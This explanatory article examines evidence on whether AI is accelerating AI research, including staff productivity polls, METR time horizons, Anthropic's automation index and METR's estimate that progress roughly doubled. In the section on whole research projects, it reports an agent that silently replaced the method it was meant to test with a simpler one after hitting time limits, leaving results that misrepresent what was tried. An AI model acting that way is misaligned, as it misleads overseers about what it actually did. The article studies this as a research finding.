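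Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in March 2026 by asking 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and it cites research by METR showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

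By October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gathered the estimates through informal Slack polls and interviews. They are still people's guesses about their own productivity, and the first to adopt a new model may be the ones it helps most.

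As engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, so an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Many staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

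### Whether AI finishes longer tasks

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes the tasks its employees give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, its success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months before. Another copy of Claude scores each session, counting it as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. The kinds of task can change from month to month, so the figures understate the models' progress if staff hand over harder problems as the models improve. They overstate it if staff have learned to word their requests better.

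One outside measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, puts the longest time horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

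A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to locate that point. Two models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours might then look much the same. METR needs longer tasks to tell them apart, and people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own tests. In February 2026 it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. People who know the work well can notice weaknesses that a test would miss, but 16 is a small sample for a judgement about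 risk.

Models' results are uneven on the tests they have not yet mastered. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' own reports indicate that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. GPT-6 likewise fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. One possible reason is that a model gets a score after every attempt at an optimisation problem, but may see no sign of progress on a bug until it finds the cause.

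Anthropic tests how much faster models can make training code run, which is an optimisation problem of this kind. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold by April 2026. The company warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code.

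In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. Weeks saved on a model that a company uses would be stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but outsiders cannot tell which part of the work GPT-5.6 Sol did or how often people had to step in.

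### Anthropic's automation index

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index is the most detailed attempt so far to measure AI's share of a laboratory's research. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each month Anthropic examines internal records, including Slack messages, and Claude uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much of each task AI did. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads" under supervision.

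Globaia lists the share of work that Claude led in each month of 2026:

| Month | Share that Claude led |
|---|---:|
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5.

Claude rates its own contribution, so Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. Claude and staff gave the same rating 59 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 per cent of the time. Two employees rating the same task gave the same rating only 35 per cent of the time. Claude's ratings therefore don't look wildly generous. But most of the disagreements were by a single level, and the 26 per cent figure depends on the line between levels 3 and 4. If Claude often put tasks on the wrong side of that line, that figure could be well off. The low agreement between employees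 suggests that the line is hard to draw.

The rise since March is more convincing than the level in any one month, because a rater who is too generous by the same amount every month still gets the direction right. The rise would be less convincing if newer versions of Claude rated more generously than older ones. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key measurements.

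An index of this kind can rise a long way before AI takes over much research judgement. Epoch AI has roughly rated how frontier laboratories typically work, and it puts writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs at level 4. It puts choosing what to work on, dividing up computing power and deciding which models to release at level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. Claude could therefore have come to lead a quarter of Anthropic's work without choosing any of its research problems.

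### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested a small part of research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from Claude Code sessions in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

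Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second would suggest the better move about 42 per cent of the time. That could make it very useful, especially if the researcher could tell which of its suggestions to take.

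Another weakness of the test is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess the result of the alternative, and an idea that looks excellent on paper can fail in experiments.

Some other evidence suggests that AI can judge research ideas reasonably well. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted more accurately than experts, in some situations, which ideas would succeed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study whose reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, so a model that chooses well could eventually run an investigation by itself. But a good investigator also has to notice when the whole chain is leading nowhere, and agents have done badly at this on complete projects.

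### Whole research projects

Anthropic's agents did very well on the problem of supervising stronger models, using about $18,000 of computing power, but they had a score to guide them. Most research questions have no such score, and agents have been much less successful without one.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as generating ideas, planning experiments and outlining the paper, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the attempts failed. In one of them, the agent ran into time limits after 1 per cent of a planned training run. It then rewrote the program to use a simpler and more familiar method, abandoning the idea the experiment was meant to test.

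Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and they saw some form of it in all three failures. It is a serious fault in an automated researcher because the replacement program may run perfectly and produce plausible results, and a person reading only those results might conclude that the original idea had failed when nobody had tried it.

The fourth attempt led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra rated AI's share of the experimental design, coding and writing at 95 per cent or more. But people chose the field and the final ideas, after asking the researchers whose papers had inspired them. People also stopped most of the failed experiments, so the attempts provide little evidence about whether the agents would have stopped by themselves. The attempts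 also used models from 2025, which are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026.

Conference acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, had two committees review some of the same papers in 2014 and 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

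Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. An agent received each paper's main research question, without the methods or findings. One or more of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the papers weren't public, and these authors had spent months thinking about the same question.

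One question concerned the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble the data it was meant to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days of working time, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. They could search the web, start other agents and get AI reviews of their drafts.

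The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research itself went badly. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses much like the original researchers' own, but gave up on them after small, unconvincing tests. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches and settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such method existed. Its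 reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents handled criticism poorly. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by qualifying their claims when they needed to rethink the experiments. They also treated a fatal flaw much like a minor one, because both appeared in the same long list of complaints.

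This suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, a laboratory could use AI's judgments to train models to do better research, much as it uses automatic tests to train them to write better programs. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about drawing this conclusion because both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

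Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software and found nearly all the same faults, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one system. But they had not yet tested the newest models, and Anthropic was using stronger ones internally by autumn.

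It is also unclear how much frontier AI development depends on research of this kind. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company says Claude is already good at this, and concludes that progress will speed up and the gains will compound even if Claude never develops good research taste.

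The first half of that conclusion is plausible. Kirgis and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since a laboratory could get a lot of use from agents that cannot write a good paper. Whether the gains keep compounding depends on whether the share of work left to people keeps shrinking.

### Whether progress as a whole is faster

If automation matters as much as the staff polls suggest, models should be improving faster. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The best evidence since then is METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

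METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, but other reasonable methods gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, including about 15 interviews, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

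The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors in 2025, in which case some of its later progress was catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make those models look better and later progress look slower than it was. METR doesn't choose between these explanations.

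Much also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that one can argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend, but few outsiders can examine them.

People were arguing about the Mythos Preview jump in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model's scores, suggested that the model might simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again once training runs returned to their usual rate of growth. Ramez Naam, who had written about Intel's self-improvement in 2010, said that the jump looked less impressive after he used Claude to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale. The analysis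 didn't verify his calculation and pointed out a possible error in it.

METR's later investigation suggests that larger training runs do not explain the whole change. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started expanding its training runs faster, The Indian Express reports. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Outsiders can check this part least, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

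Anthropic's estimates have been slightly lower. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to thezvi, Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. With so much uncertainty, "just below two" and "about two" are practically the same estimate, though they can sound very different to someone asking whether the company has crossed a threshold.

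### Why twelvefold productivity might only double progress

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, far less than the twelvefold speed-up that staff report. Staff may be exaggerating, but both figures could be right. By Amdahl's law, if staff did their own work twelve times faster and that work used to take 45 per cent of a project's time, the whole project would be 1.7 times as fast. The other 55 per cent might be spent waiting for experiments and training runs.

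The two figures also cover different periods. The twelvefold estimate is for the newest internal model, which staff had used for at most a few months, while the benchmark trend covers a year. A finished successor may not yet include the discoveries people made with the newest model, so progress could speed up further even if nobody became more productive.

This is one reason to think, as Chan and colleagues do, that the newest systems are near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises by about 9 per cent per index point, below the 15 per cent needed, but their estimate does not cover the latest internal models. METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation and warned that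 it might have missed something.

The staff polls fit this view less well than they seem to. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, research productivity would double every four and a half to five points, or about every two months at 29 points a year. Staff reported that it doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model over "a few months". If that took three months, the gain was about 10 per cent a point, which is close to the old estimate and still below the threshold. This calculation is rough, because the gap between the two models may have been larger or smaller than the average trend implies. It also treats productivity as the whole of research effort, which makes the loop look stronger than it is.

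Others are more alarmed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A company can cross such a threshold with a large one-off speed-up, so this doesn't mean the acceleration is sustaining itself. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts start from automated coding, put METR's findings into its model in November 2026. Globaia reports that all six forecasters involved now expect an AI researcher better than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

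That forecast depends on each gain making the next one come faster. If that happens, the forecasters' model gives four to five years of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate. If the speed-up was a one-time jump and the pace now holds steady, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth. METR's data fit both possibilities, because one change of slope in October 2025 cannot show whether another will follow. After a one-time jump, Anthropic's models would keep gaining about 29 points a year. If the speed-up reinforces itself, their rate of gain should rise again, even if the company adds people and chips no faster than before.
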